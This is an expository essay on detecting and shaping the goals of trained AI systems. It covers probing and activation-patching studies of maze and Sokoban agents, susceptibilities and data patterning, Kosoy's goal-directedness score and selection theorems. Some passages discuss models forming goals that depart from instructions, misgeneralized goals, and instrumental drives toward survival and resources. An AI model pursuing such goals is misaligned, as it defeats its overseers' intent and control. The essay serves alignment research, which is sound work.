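Arghal and colleagues followed this approach with GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded the model's activity just before it began to reason about a maze, and trained a probe to predict what each cell of the maze contained. A small non-linear probe was right for about 70% of cells. On 11 by 11 mazes it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It located walls imprecisely but was good at finding the model's own position and the goal square. Even in 15 by 15 mazes, its top predictions for these two were less than two steps off on average.

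They then asked whether the decoded map could explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded map. So some apparent failures may come from a blurred representation of the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. But a move can fit a wrong map by chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the model closer to any given square, so many mistakes would look correct on a map with the goal in a random place. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (86.9% against 82.5%, averaged over the maze sizes). Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to a single best guess. When they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did.

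Plans were harder to decode than maps. A probe could predict the model's next move 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. For longer plans, however, probing worked better before the model reasoned. A probe applied at that point got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, which is low, although random guessing would succeed about once in a thousand.

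To test whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues took activity from a run in which the model or the goal square was in a different place and copied it into the original run. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, although probes could decode the map from those layers. Copying all the layers together always changed it. The second result is less informative than it seems, because copying every layer at the positions that describe the maze amounts to showing the model a different maze. They say that establishing a causal link is still an open challenge.

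The model's goal also came from the prompt, which instructed it to walk to the square marked G. The study therefore provides more evidence about how a language model represents a task than about any goal it acquired in training.

### Plans that researchers can change

Researchers have had more success with interventions in agents that learned from reward. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban agent that had no built-in planner. For each square, linear probes could decode which direction the agent would step onto it from and which way it would push a box off it. The researchers could steer the agent onto a different route by adding the matching patterns to the network's activity. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network of the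 same type and also found plans that reached many moves ahead and influenced the agent's actions.

This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because it shows that the network acts on the plan. We can also see from the plan's end point where the agent is heading before it gets there. But if the mouse's network contained a plan that ended in the top-left cell, where the cheese was, we still wouldn't know whether the mouse was planning to reach the cheese or the corner. We would have to find out what determines where the plan ends.

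An experiment on a maze-solving network comes close to reading a goal from inside a network. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini et al., 2023) examined a network with 3.5 million parameters. Halfway through it, the researchers found several channels (groups of activations) that seemed to depend mainly on where the cheese was in the maze. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another random maze. If the cheese was at the same coordinates in both mazes, the network behaved roughly as before, but if it was somewhere else, the behaviour changed significantly. They could also draw the network towards a nearby location by changing one of its tens of thousands of activations. This worked reliably for targets in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere.

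Swapping activity in this way distinguishes a network that only represents the cheese from one that also uses it to choose where to go, which no probe can do alone. A network that seeks the corner might have channels that track the cheese, but changing the cheese's position in those channels wouldn't redirect it. A person still has to propose the goal to be tested, and here the researchers had to suspect the cheese first.

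### Susceptibilities: reading structure from the landscape

These methods all came from interpretability research. Singular learning theory has its own tool for reading networks, called susceptibilities, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope to use. The term comes from physics, where a susceptibility measures how much a material responds to a small outside influence, such as a weak magnetic field. For a neural network, the influence is a small change in the training data.

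Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, estimate susceptibilities in a small language model as follows:

1. Choose one part of the network, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), and hold the rest fixed.
2. Sample many settings of that part's weights near the trained ones, as in estimating the learning coefficient.
3. For each setting, record how much the loss on all the data rises, and how much the loss on one particular word in one context changes.
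4. Calculate the covariance of these two quantities, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The susceptibility is minus this number.

Suppose three samples raise the overall loss by 1, 2 and 3 units, and raise the extra loss on the word "cat" by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance is about 0.067, so the susceptibility is −0.067. Changes to the head that hurt the model in general also make it worse at predicting "cat", which suggests that the head helps to predict the word. A positive value suggests that the head makes the model worse at predicting the word. Baker and colleagues apply this reading after subtracting each head's average. The theory shows that the same number also gives the effect of making the word slightly more common in the training data, so researchers can estimate that effect without retraining the network.

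They applied this to a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table of heads and words. The strongest pattern concerned where words begin and end. The next separated the other heads from those of the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit helps predict "cat" the next time "the" comes up. The same separation appeared in all four random seeds they tried. Earlier work had already identified the circuit by other means, so the result is a good check on the method but not a discovery.

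*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated 780,000 sets of susceptibilities for a model with 14 million parameters and found that they fall into clusters. These correspond to hundreds of patterns in text, including words that start sentences, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. The model responds to these patterns, but none of them describes a goal, and a model that only predicts text might have no goals to find.

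Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the method to agents in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*. They replaced the loss with regret and studied an agent that learns in stages in a simple grid world. They argue that susceptibilities reveal changes inside the network during training that one can't detect by studying its policy. That would help distinguish the lookup table from the route-finder, which behave identically on the open grid. But a change in a network's susceptibilities doesn't identify its goal. A person would still have to work out which data the changed part responds to, and then whether that part steers the agent.

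### Patterning: writing structure through the data

If susceptibilities give the effect of the data on a network's structure, one can reverse the calculation and ask which data would produce a given structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the relationship as

dμ = χ dh,

where dh is a small change in the mix of training data, χ is the table of susceptibilities, and dμ is the resulting change in structure. They choose the dμ they want and solve for the smallest dh that produces it.

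For example, suppose a network can learn a good solution or a bad one, and two kinds of training example affect how complex each solution is. Adding a unit of type A raises the good solution's complexity by 1 and the bad one's by 3. Adding a unit of type B raises the good one's by 3 and the bad one's by 1. Adding half a unit of A and removing half a unit of B therefore lowers the good solution's complexity by 1 and raises the bad one's by 1. Since the posterior gives more probability to the less complex of two solutions that fit the data equally well, this change should favour the good one.

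Wang and Murfet tested this on a task that resembles the mouse's problem. A transformer has to decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested, so "(())" is correct and "(()" is not. The training set leaves out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Checking the nesting therefore fits all the training data, but so does just counting the brackets of each type and checking that the numbers match. The two rules give different answers only on the omitted strings, just as seeking the cheese and seeking the corner lead to different behaviour only in situations missing from training.

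They measured susceptibilities in networks that had learned each rule, found the training examples that affected the two rules most differently, and made more examples of the same kinds. Then they trained 100 new networks on each version of the data and tested them on the missing strings. A network that checks nesting should score close to 1, and one that only counts should score close to 0.

| Training data | Average score on the missing strings |
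|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets | 0.004 |
| More strings whose opening and closing brackets differ in number by two | 0.497 |

In the second case, all 100 networks learned to count. Both rules reject all the added strings, so no example in any of these training sets distinguishes them. Designers could use a method like this when they can't produce or reward the situations that distinguish two goals, unlike training against an adversary, which requires those situations.

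The added data in the last row moved the networks in the intended direction, but for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet chose these strings to make the counting rule more complex. Instead, the estimated complexity of both rules fell, and the nesting rule's fell further. The equation holds for tiny changes to the data, and these were large. The method also needs networks that have already learned each rule. Wang and Murfet found theirs by testing 30 trained networks on the missing strings, so a designer who couldn't produce those strings couldn't run the same test. Perhaps the designer could recognize the two solutions in another way, such as by their internal structure.

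In a separate experiment, Wang and Murfet reduced the weight of repeated phrases in a small language model's training data to zero, which almost entirely prevented the induction circuit from forming. Giving these phrases more weight made it form earlier. Calculating the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, though Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to be lower for larger models.

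Nobody has yet used patterning to choose an agent's goal. Wang and Murfet discuss the mouse that runs to the corner as a possible application, and suggest raising the complexity of the unwanted policy by changing the mix of training examples, but describe such uses as "prospective". A first attempt could keep the cheese in the corner in every episode and vary only the mouse's starting position or the layout of the walls. If a larger share of the trained agents then sought the cheese, the method would have influenced a goal without using any training example in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

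### Motives in a model's own words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which provides a source of evidence that maze agents don't. Researchers have used this text to argue that some models form goals that depart from their instructions. The text can strongly affect what the model does. Arghal and colleagues found that by the time GPT-OSS-20B finished reasoning about a maze, it gave almost all the probability to a single move.

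Rajcic and Søgaard are wary of this evidence too. Judging a motive from a log takes much interpretation, and a log from an artificial test may be weak evidence of what the model would do in ordinary use. They would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations alongside other agents and watch how their behaviour develops, without trying to say what the agents intend. This avoids arguments about what counts as a goal, but it works only if the simulation resembles the situations the system will eventually meet. They concede that how people use these systems keeps changing.

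In May, Anthropic (2026) introduced a newer method, natural language autoencoders, for describing a network's activity in words. It jointly trains one language model to turn a pattern of activity into a written description and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Researchers do not have to supply a list of candidate goals, so a description could in principle mention one that nobody had thought of. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description can allow that and still be misleading about why the model acts as it does. Researchers who found a motive in a description would still have to test it by changing the underlying activity and checking whether the model's behaviour changed.

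## What does agent theory say about goals that learning theory does not?

The methods for interpreting a trained network all require a person to decide what would count as a goal. Agent theorists try to define that for any system that makes choices, and their equations include a symbol for the goal.

Agent theory often starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts with the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments that a short program can simulate, and updates its beliefs as it makes observations. It then follows the policy that maximizes the expected value of its utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible history of observations and actions. If U is 1 for histories in which the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 for all others, AIXI is an ideal cheese-seeker. Changing only U would make it an ideal corner-seeker.

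No part of a regret curve or a learning coefficient corresponds to the utility function U. Agent theory includes U but does not specify it. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on foundations for a theory of agents, told Will Petillo in an interview that she began to take the danger of AI seriously when she looked at the mathematics and found no reason in it for an AI to care about what humans care about. Even a perfect agent would be safe only if someone gave it the right utility function.

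AIXI is also limited in which goals it can have. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, points out that its utility depends only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. One mouse might want to reach the cheese, and another might want its input to show it reaching the cheese. They behave identically in the grid, but they would behave differently if someone could paint a false cheese into the input. AIXI can represent only the second mouse's goal. Agent theorists haven't yet agreed on how to represent the first mouse's goal, but they can at least state the difference between the two.

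### What consistent preferences imply

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows where the numbers in a utility function come from. Suppose a mouse prefers the cheese to the corner and the corner to nothing, and we offer it gambles on these outcomes. The theorem has four conditions:

- The mouse can compare any two gambles.
- Its preferences never go round in a circle.
- For some probability p, it is indifferent between getting the corner for certain and getting the cheese with probability p and nothing otherwise.
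- If it prefers one gamble to another, it still does after we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third gamble.

We can give the cheese a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If p is 0.4, the corner's utility is 0.4. Suppose we offer the mouse a choice between an even chance of the cheese or the corner and a 65% chance of the cheese. By the last condition, we can replace the corner in the first gamble with a 40% chance of the cheese, which the mouse considers equally good. The first gamble then amounts to a 50% + 20% = 70% chance of the cheese, so the mouse chooses the first gamble. The same substitution turns any gamble into some chance of the cheese, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility.

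So we can use one measured number to predict the mouse's choices among infinitely many gambles it has never faced. Learning theory has no comparable result. But the prediction holds only if the mouse still meets the four conditions in new situations, and a trained network may not meet them. The theorem also takes the mouse's preferences as given. It applies both to a mouse whose p is 0.9 and to one that would rather have nothing than cheese.

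### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The conditions are easier to meet than they look. Suppose a mouse picks the cheese over the corner, the corner over a key, and the key over the cheese. Its preferences are circular unless we count "the cheese when the corner was the alternative" and "the cheese when the key was the alternative" as different outcomes. AIXI's utility function covers whole histories, so it can make as many of these distinctions as we like. As Kosoy notes, we can take any policy and write a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. The policy is then optimal whatever the agent believes.

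Kosoy doesn't think this is a reason to give up expected utility. She treats the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as evidence for it rather than proof, and puts more weight on the theories built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She also rejects the objection that people have no utility functions. Nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers can still use its centre of mass. A utility function might be a useful approximation for a network in the same way, if we had a rule for excluding contrived ones.

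### Goals that pay for their length

Kosoy's rule is to credit a system with a goal only if the goal explains more than it costs to describe. She measures cost by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. The score of a policy π is

g(π) = sup over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that gets at least as much expected utility as π does. U can be any computable utility function with values between 0 and 1. M is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and it stands for the agent's initial beliefs, because the Solomonoff prior built on M favours environments that M can simulate with a short program. "Sup" means the highest value that the bracket reaches or approaches.

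The first term in the bracket is therefore the length of the shortest program that does as well as the policy at achieving U, and the second is the length needed to state the goal and the beliefs together. The score is high if the goal is easy to state but hard to achieve as well as the policy does. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to making it an agent. AIXI's score is infinite because no computable policy does as well.

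Kosoy also considers a variant that replaces the first term with log(1/P), where P is the probability that a randomly drawn policy would do as well, with shorter programs more likely to be drawn. If P is one in a million, this term is about 20 bits. She slightly prefers the version with the shortest program because she knows more about its properties. Nobody knows whether the two versions agree up to a constant.

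### Scoring the cheese and the corner

Kosoy's prior covers every computable environment, so we can't work out real scores by hand. We can simplify by fixing the mouse's beliefs so that it expects only the mazes we list. The lengths below are invented.

In the first case, the cheese is always in the top-left corner of the open grid, as in training with α = 0. Every episode then has the same utility under "reach the cheese" as under "reach the corner", so a policy that does as well as the mouse on one goal does as well on the other. The shortest such policy for both goals is "left to the wall, then up". Suppose this policy takes 20 bits to describe, the cheese goal takes 30 and the corner goal takes 25. The goals then score −10 and −5, and the scores differ only because the goals' descriptions differ in length.

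That difference doesn't justify choosing the corner. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and switching languages can change a length by a constant that could easily be more than 5 bits. Both scores are also negative, so a fixed habit describes this mouse better than any goal does. The learning coefficient λ also breaks ties by complexity, but it measures how precisely the network's own parameters must be set, so it is more closely connected to what training might produce.

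Now suppose that the cheese can be anywhere, that there are inner walls, and that the mouse always takes a shortest route to the cheese. Suppose also that the shortest program for doing this takes 200 bits.

| Proposed goal | Bits to state the goal | Bits in the shortest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | 30 | 200 | 170 |
| Reach the corner | 25 | 20 or fewer | −5 or less |
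| Avoid the cheese | 32 | 5 or fewer | −27 or less |
| Make exactly the moves this mouse makes | about 200 | 200 | about 0 |

The corner scores badly because the mouse rarely goes there, and a mouse that runs left and then up gets there more often. The contrived goal scores about zero because describing it takes as many bits as describing the mouse. "Avoid the cheese", which is half of Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse explanation, also scores badly, because every policy avoids cheese at least as well as this mouse does, including "always go up", which might take 5 bits to describe.

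Kosoy presents her measure as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, but it deals with their example partly by assumption. The formula includes only explanations in which the agent is good at getting what it wants, which excludes the explanation that the agent reliably picks the worst move. That seems reasonable for a trained network, because training has selected it for success at something.

The measure can also separate goals from beliefs. A mouse might run to the corner because it likes corners or because it expects hidden cheese there. For each explanation, K(U, M) is the combined description length of the goal and the belief. If both explanations account for the behaviour equally well, the one with the shorter total ranks higher.

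### Can the score single out one goal?

The formula considers every computable utility function, so nobody has to list the candidate goals. The other methods for ranking goals can't pick a goal that people forgot to list. The formula scores "reach whatever is bright in the red grid" by the same rule as "reach the yellow line", and would rank the first higher if it explained the agent's choices better relative to its length.

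Nobody can carry out this search, however, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Someone who writes a 200-bit route-finder has shown that 200 bits are enough, but a shorter program might exist. The score is a difference between two such lengths, so an estimate could be too high or too low.

The measure also has trouble with imperfect agents. If the mouse walks straight towards the cheese and gets stuck behind walls, a short rule does as well as the mouse, and the score for seeking cheese drops sharply. A perfect planner could also score lower than expected, because a program that finds the shortest route through a maze is short, even if it takes a long time to run. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and Kosoy expects to replace it with a measure that accounts for limited computing power.

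Even with unlimited computing power, more than one goal might get the highest score. Kosoy considers the easiest case, in which the prior is known and the policy is optimal for some utility function. She conjectured that any two utility functions for which the policy is optimal differ only by rescaling and shifting in the neighbourhood of any given history, much like the utility functions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. She has since marked the conjecture as false in that form, though other versions might be true. She doesn't expect an answer for systems with low scores, since there is no standard way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, for example.

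*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) presents a less general measure that researchers can calculate, along with algorithms and small experiments. Researchers can apply it to one known utility function, a class of them, or a set of variables. The last option requires them to specify the least, since they can test whether the mouse's choices depend on pursuing something about the cheese's position without specifying what the mouse wants. They still have to choose the variables, and with the red-grid and green-grid agents they would probably have chosen colour and shape.

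None of these measures refers to training. Kosoy comes closest with another conjecture, that a program that generates policies at random can't produce policies whose average score is much higher than the length of the program. We could treat a training run as such a program, with the random seed supplying the randomness and the data counting toward its length. The conjecture would then limit how much agency training produces on average, though the limit would be very loose for a model trained on a large part of the internet. We could not use it to determine which goals the policies have.

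### From good performance to inner structure

Selection theorems start from performance instead. If a system does well enough at certain tasks, a selection theorem shows that it must contain a certain structure, whether a person, evolution or gradient descent produced it. John Wentworth's programme aims at a general result of this kind. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, gives the premise and the conclusion that he hopes someone will connect:

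- Premise: a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a relatively small set of states.
- Conclusion: the system very probably contains a model of the world and a search process.

He uses "search process" to mean a part that takes a description of a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan for it. The rest of the system interacts with that part only by giving it the goal and receiving the plan. A proof that the system behaves as if it had such parts would not count, because two systems can behave identically and differ inside. This excludes coherence theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

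Nobody has proved this, although Thomas Kwa offered a $5,000 prize for a proof. If it were true of a mouse's network, a goal would enter the search process at one place in the network, and researchers could look there for the mouse's goal instead of testing one guess after another. But they could not predict from the theorem whether they would find cheese or the corner, since a search process that accepts a broad range of goals works with either.

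The premise needs care because a nuclear bomb changes distant parts of the world very reliably and a virus makes a whole population cough, yet neither contains a planner. Commenters on Wentworth's post suggested excluding bombs because they do the same thing wherever they go off. A virus that can't adapt fails once people become immune, so it doesn't steer the world robustly.

A more serious objection is that good performance alone doesn't require an agent to have a separate world model. One commenter described an agent that starts with a plan and repeatedly samples models of the world. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan a little in the direction that model recommends, in proportion to the score. In the long run, it should arrive at the same plan as an agent with a separate world model, but it never stores an overall picture of the world. The commenter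 thought it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient agents do have a separate world model.

Efficiency also matters because some tasks have too many situations for a network to memorize a move for each. The mouse's open grid has 14,520 arrangements, and a network could store a move for every one. If any of the 121 open cells could also be a wall, there would be up to 2^121 layouts, or about 3 × 10^36, far too many for any network to store in a table. A network that did well on nearly all of them would need a shorter method, though that method could be a collection of rough rules rather than a planner.

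A process that optimizes successfully in a wide range of worlds seems to need a model of which world it is in, and in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) asks how to prove this. He also asks how to measure objectively what a system is optimizing for. The two questions may need quite different answers, because a mouse needs the same map of a maze whether it wants to reach the cheese or the corner.

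### What low regret forces an agent to know

The proven selection theorems concern this map. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reports that Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that researchers can recover a model of how the environment works from the policy of a sufficiently competent agent. They make the strong assumptions that the agent observes everything, its policy is deterministic, and its regret is small even in the worst case. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices reveal what each action would cause, not just what usually accompanies it.

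Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average and allows policies that choose at random. The method makes the agent bet. Suppose the mouse's floor is slippery, so trying to go left succeeds 80% of the time. We ask the mouse to try going left from a certain cell ten times. Before starting, it must commit to one of two goals, "at most k attempts will succeed" or "more than k will succeed". We repeat this for every k from 0 to 10.

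Someone who had never seen the floor could estimate how slippery it is from an ideal mouse's bets. The mouse bets on "more than k" when k is 7 or less, since the chance of more than 7 successes is 68%. It bets on "at most k" when k is 8 or more, since the chance of at most 8 successes is 62%. It therefore bets on "more" for eight values of k, from 0 to 7. Nayebi's estimate is this count minus a half, divided by the number of attempts, or (8 − 0.5)/10 = 0.75. With 100 attempts, the same calculation gives 0.795.

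Real agents make some bad bets, and the theorem limits how much this matters. If the right bet wins 90% of the time and the agent picks the wrong one in a tenth of cases, its chance of success falls from 90% to 82%, a loss of about 9% of what it could have achieved. So an agent with little regret can't often be on the wrong side of a bet that isn't close. For one choice of the constants in Nayebi's theorem, the average error in the estimated probabilities is at most about

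1.73/√n + 1.5δ,

where n is the number of attempts and δ is the average share of achievable success that the agent loses. With 10,000 attempts and a loss of 2%, the error is at most about 0.05, ignoring terms that shrink as 1/n. With one attempt, the agent doesn't need an accurate model.

These are the theorem's other premises:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes them exactly.
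- The rules don't change over time.
- Actions make a difference, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

Nayebi extends the approach to agents that observe only part of their situation, and concludes that they need something like memory and beliefs. Even when an agent observes its whole situation, the bets can show how often going left works, but not whether a mouse that slipped while going left would also have slipped at that moment if it had gone up.

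Nayebi's theorem doesn't identify a goal either, because the experimenter supplies the goals. Each bet is a goal given to the agent as an input, and the theorem assumes that the agent pursues these goals well on average. The mouse's network takes no instructions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem might apply to a system that takes instructions, such as a language model, but the system's competence at the goals it receives doesn't tell us what it would do without instructions.

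Another of Nayebi's results shows that, under certain assumptions, any two agents whose regret on the test tasks approaches zero must draw the same distinctions between situations, as far as those distinctions matter for the tasks. This lets us predict part of the content of an agent's representations from its tasks, much as Karkada and colleagues predicted the features of word embeddings from word counts. But two such agents could still pursue opposite goals once the tests were over. Nayebi adds that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that the goals never test. If the cheese never leaves the corner, the mouse can achieve low regret without representing the cheese and the corner separately.

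### Useful means for unknown ends

Agent theory does make one kind of prediction about the content of an agent's goals when the final goal is unknown. This is instrumental convergence, and the examples Kosoy gives Petillo are survival, resources and greater intelligence. Elliott and colleagues tried to connect instrumental convergence to the geometry of regret.

Suppose a mouse wants to reach one particular cell of the open grid and we don't know which. A wall cuts off 80 of the 121 cells, and the door in it needs a key that lies on the mouse's side. A mouse that plans well will fetch the key if its goal is one of those 80 cells. If every cell is equally likely to be the goal, we can predict with 66% confidence that it will go for the key. If we add a hawk that ends the episode by catching the mouse, avoiding the hawk helps with all the goals except those the mouse can reach before the hawk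 does. We can make these predictions without examining the training data.

But the 66% figure is calculated by treating every goal as equally likely, and training doesn't produce all goals equally often. If training usually produces mice that seek the corner, and the corner is on their side of the wall, most trained mice will ignore the key. To predict what most trained agents will do, we would need the probability that training produces each goal, which agent theory doesn't provide.

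The prediction also assumes an agent that plans, and such an agent should leave a key that opens nothing. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents tried to reach keys that were already in their inventory, and the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes fetched a key in a maze with no door. A habit formed when keys were useful explains both results better than planning does. An experimenter can test between the two explanations by removing the doors.

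Kosoy also cites Nate Soares's argument that enough optimization of almost any kind will eventually produce capable agents, as evolution did, because capability helps with so many things. Nothing similar draws agents towards human values, which are one narrow set among the many that a capable agent could have. If this is right, we should expect theories of training to predict competence more easily than goals. But Soares's argument is about optimization in general. A particular network trained on a particular data set may tend strongly towards one goal, as the mouse does towards the corner, and learning theorists could discover that tendency.

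### Should research start from networks or from agents?

Researchers disagree about which kind of theory to develop first. The forum post *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues for starting with the theory of neural networks. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's worry that the shallow habits that make AI systems behave well will stop working once the systems become much more capable. Work on agent foundations is partly a response to such worries.

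The post argues that the more researchers assume about future AI systems, the more they can prove, but the more likely they are to be wrong. It claims that researchers who expect future systems to resemble the language models of 2023 assume too much, while those who expect only some kind of agent assume too little to make progress. Its compromise is to assume that future systems will be neural networks, which researchers can study now. The post claims that a general theory of agents is unlikely to explain the gap between the goal designers reward and the goal a system acquires, because that gap arises from how people build the system.

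The experiments with mice and coloured lines support this for the question of which goal training produces. Agents with the same architecture and reward split between the red and green grids because of how images encode yellow and how each network was initialized. Nobody could have predicted this split from axioms about preferences. Reflecting the maze also changes where the mouse runs, and we can't predict the new direction from a theory that leaves out the maze.

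The problem could arise in any process that selects systems for their results, so the claim that it belongs only to networks goes too far. Kosoy includes evolution among the processes that can produce agents by accident. She also describes the problem for learning algorithms in general, where a learner settles on a hypothesis that itself encodes an agent with other aims. The post is right, though, that the resulting goal depends on the details of the process.

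The post's examples of progress are mostly about what networks can do, rather than what goals they pursue. In one, networks seem to learn a series of separate abilities, most useful first, which would explain why their error falls smoothly as they grow. The post infers that a small, powerful "core" of intelligence is unlikely to appear suddenly late in training, because the network would have learned it earlier. In another, researchers cut a trained image network down to a fifth of its size, reset the remaining parameters to their initial values and retrained it, and it did about as well as the original. The closest to a finding about goals is research inspired by singular learning theory, in which parts of a network implement different ways of generalizing from the same data. The post acknowledges that other researchers contest such findings, and that this kind of work can't help specify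 an ideal utility function.

Kosoy gives Petillo several reasons for starting with agents. She thinks today's algorithms may not be the ones that produce the most powerful AI. She also wants a theory that covers people, so that an AI system could learn their values. And she thinks the broadest level is the right one for asking what it means for a system to be "aligned". A related point in a reply to the forum post is that human values would have to survive when trained networks replace people as the most intelligent systems, and then survive further changes, perhaps to programs that those networks write or to systems that learn more like brains do.

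The need for a general definition of "goal" is a better argument for agent theory than the possibility of systems other than neural networks, since the question here is only about neural networks. To check whether a network's successor has kept its goal, we need a definition that applies to both, and we can't get one by comparing parameters if the two have different kinds of parameters. The problem arises for neural networks too. In CoinRun, the agent's actor moved right while its critic valued being near the wall, and we have to decide which of these, if either, is the agent's goal before a theory can predict it.

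But researchers don't always need to define a goal before they can predict behavior. Langosco and colleagues watched agents run past the coin and could predict that other agents from the same training would do so too. Explaining why was harder. Defining goals too early could also mislead researchers. If a language model pursues different things in different conversations, a single utility function might describe it poorly. Kosoy begins with the simplest model and complicates it only when necessary. This is a sensible way to build a theory, but it doesn't show that the simple model fits.

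Kosoy also argues that nobody can extrapolate safely from measurements without a theory, because a trend can hold until the system suddenly changes its behaviour. For example, someone who studied the mouse only during the corner phase would not expect it to switch to the cheese later. But Elliott and colleagues predicted that regret would fall in sudden steps, using a theory of the landscape that does not involve utility. Kosoy's argument supports using a theory rather than fitting trends, and a theory of deep learning would meet that need as well as a theory of agents would.

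Altair doesn't work on networks, mainly for practical reasons. Far more people already study machine learning, and he thinks the first task is to clarify what optimization and agency are, not to explain something already observed. One reader asked how researchers would know they were making progress without experiments. Another answered that founding a field takes time, and that Einstein thought about light for about ten years before he had a theory he could publish. Both points are fair, but it can take years to tell a failed definition from an unfinished one, whereas a forecast that most mice will seek the corner is shown to be wrong as soon as most of them don't.

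Kosoy hopes that a theory of deep learning will eventually be combined with her theory of agents, and that the combination could support proofs about real systems. Brown and Young's maze model already combines the two on a very small scale, with a variable for the agent's goal and an equation for how training changes that goal.
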